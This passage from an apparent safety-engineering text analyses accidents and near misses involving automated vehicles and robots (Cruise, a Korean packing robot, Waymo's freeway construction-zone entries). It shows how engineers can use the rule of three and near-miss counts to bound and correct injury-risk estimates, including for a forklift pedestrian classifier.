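The case also shows why a timeline has to continue until the machine has stopped. Cruise's staff first worked from a 14-second video that ended before the dragging, and they drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood leading to the car, but the company's leaders did not learn of this in time. A 45-second video later showed the whole event.

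Cruise recalled the collision software in November 2023. According to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the recall affected 950 vehicles and concerned cases such as a pedestrian lying low on the ground in front of the car. Koopman (2024) notes that many of the company's leaders also lost their jobs and that it cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

### The man and the box

In November 2023, an industrial robot killed a worker at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The Korea Times (2023), citing police via the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently identified him as a box, and Asia Business Daily made the same claim in its headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. If that were true, it would be an unusually simple case of a fatal misclassification.

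The police soon gave a different account. Kim, in the Associated Press report *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, quotes the head of the local investigation as saying that the robot did not use artificial intelligence and simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Another police official said that it was "clearly not a case" of a robot confusing a human with a box. Security video suggested that the man had approached the robot holding a box, which probably triggered the robot.

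If the official was right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the robot reached for it because it could not recognise the person holding it. A better box detector would not have prevented the accident. The accident would resemble the hazards that Smith and colleagues describe, in which a component works as expected but its output is still dangerous.

According to the police, the man worked for a company that installed such robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. The robot pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. Early evidence pointed to human error, but the police were still investigating whether the machine had a technical defect or was unsafe in other ways.

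To complete the counterfactual analysis, investigators would need to know why the robot could move at full force while someone was checking it. A fence with a switch that cut the power, or a slow mode for maintenance, might have saved the worker regardless of what the sensor detected. "Human error" alone is not a sufficient explanation, because people who test sensors on a packing robot can be expected to hold boxes in front of them.

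### Wrong decisions without reported injuries

In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway sections closed for construction. None of the published accounts reports an injury. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one such incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where the cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

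Waymo gave two possible explanations for the May entries. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The recall document joins these with "and/or", so it does not show how many entries involved a misclassification. If the software recognised the zone but gave priority to another hazard, the planning software needs to change, and better labels might not help.

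Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for an update meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Slowing down can reduce harm even if the car recognises the zone too late to stay out of it.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but on 5 November three of its cars entered another active closure, on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It said the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

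Near misses like these can show engineers that most of the steps from error to injury are possible, and which barrier remained at the end. When a car is in a closed lane, the only other condition needed for an injury may be a worker standing in its path.

There are several reasons why nobody may have been hurt:

- **Luck.** The workers may have been standing elsewhere when the cars came through. An entry an hour later could have ended differently with exactly the same software error.
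- **Low exposure.** According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), the company had offered driverless freeway rides in California only since November 2025, and it paused them for part of that time. Construction zones also make up only a small part of most journeys.
- **Other people's reactions.** Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a video of the encounter with the highway patrol, in which an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to force it to slow down. In an earlier incident, described in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger said that police chased the car after it had sped up in a construction zone.

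A Waymo that failed to recognise a closure might still have detected a worker and braked. The recall document does not show whether any car had to do this, so the absence of injuries is not evidence that this safeguard works.

Potter also reports Waymo's figure of 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Even if that is accurate for all Waymo's driving, it is weak evidence of how safe the cars are in construction zones. A car could be much safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and more dangerous in construction zones, and the average would hardly change if it seldom drove through them.

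### How much an injury-free record can prove

Engineers can put a limit on what a record without injuries shows. Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, they set this equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which also gives the earlier limit of about 3 in 10,000 for 10,000 simulated runs without a crash. The approximation works well for large n, but with only a few trials it is better to solve the equation exactly.

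The recall document and the DMV's statement together describe 16 entries into construction zones over four days (1, 5, 7 and 3 per day). If none caused an injury and the entries were independent, the probability of injury per entry could still be as high as 17 per cent. But cars that enter closures on the same day may encounter the same cones and the same gap between workers. If each day counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to 53 per cent. The real risk may be far lower, but these entries are not enough evidence to establish that.

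Engineers can use the same rule to judge a repair. If no Waymo entered a closed construction zone in the 133 days from 25 June to 4 November, as the published accounts suggest, the daily probability of at least one entry could still have been 3/133, or 2.3 per cent. That is about one day with an entry every six weeks. Four months without an entry were therefore weak evidence that the update had solved the problem, especially if the company was driving less on freeways at first.

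Choosing what to count as a trial is often harder than the calculation. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had driven the test route about 50,000 times. The NTSB's list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents across all of Uber's test locations includes no collision with a pedestrian. Applied to those runs, the rule gives an upper limit of about one pedestrian collision per 17,000 runs, which sounds reassuring.

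But most of those runs probably did not include anyone crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk. If one run in 500 did, the record would contain only 100 relevant encounters, and the limit would be 3 per cent per encounter. Operators may also have braked in some of those encounters. If so, the record would apply to the software when supervised by an attentive operator, but not when supervised by someone watching a television programme.

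The types of earlier incidents also gave little warning. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit Uber's car, 25 of them in rear-end crashes. Some of these rear-end crashes might have followed braking for something that was not there, but the NTSB does not give their causes.

Cruise's record has a similar limitation. The San Francisco accident was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. That one injury raises the upper limit on the injury rate from one per 1.7 million miles to about one per million. Neither figure is much help in judging the decision to pull over after a collision, because the car makes that decision only after hitting something. Before the accident, Cruise's cars may never have had to make it with a person trapped underneath.

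### Correcting the estimate for the forklift

Near misses happen more often than injuries, so engineers can use them to correct an estimate much sooner. The earlier event tree for the forklift, with 20 encounters per truck a year and a persistent miss in 1 of 1,000, gave an estimate of 0.0005 injuries per truck a year.

Suppose a company runs 100 such trucks for a year without an injury. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03 injuries per truck a year, which is 60 times the estimate. The clean record neither confirms nor contradicts the estimate, since the company should have expected only 0.05 injuries among all its trucks.

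Now suppose the company also recorded near misses:

| Step | Expected in 2,000 encounters | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent misses | 2 | 10 |
| Truck moving dangerously fast | 1 | 5 |
| Driver fails to act | 0.1 | 2 |
| Pedestrian fails to escape | 0.05 | 0 |

If the original miss rate were correct, ten or more misses would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 such years. The engineer should therefore replace 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 200. The drivers failed to act in 2 of 5 cases, or 40 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 85 per cent. The 10 per cent assumed in the event tree could still be right. Using both recorded rates gives:

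20 × 1/200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01 injuries per truck a year

The new figure is 20 times the original estimate, although nobody has been hurt. If the engineer changes only the miss rate, the result is 0.0025, five times the original. The drivers' behaviour accounts for the rest of the difference, so it is the next thing to test.

The company can check its analysis this way only if it finds out when the classifier misses someone. The classifier doesn't record the people it overlooks, so the trucks need an independent record, such as laser scanner data or video that someone reviews. Sudden detections are also a clue, because a person who first appears in the classifier's log 3 metres ahead in an open aisle was probably visible for some time before that. Workers' reports will leave out near misses that nobody noticed, and a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more willing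 to make them.

If the developers then retrain the classifier, the old count no longer applies. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the new version persistently misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 encounters without such a miss, which takes 100 trucks a year and a half.
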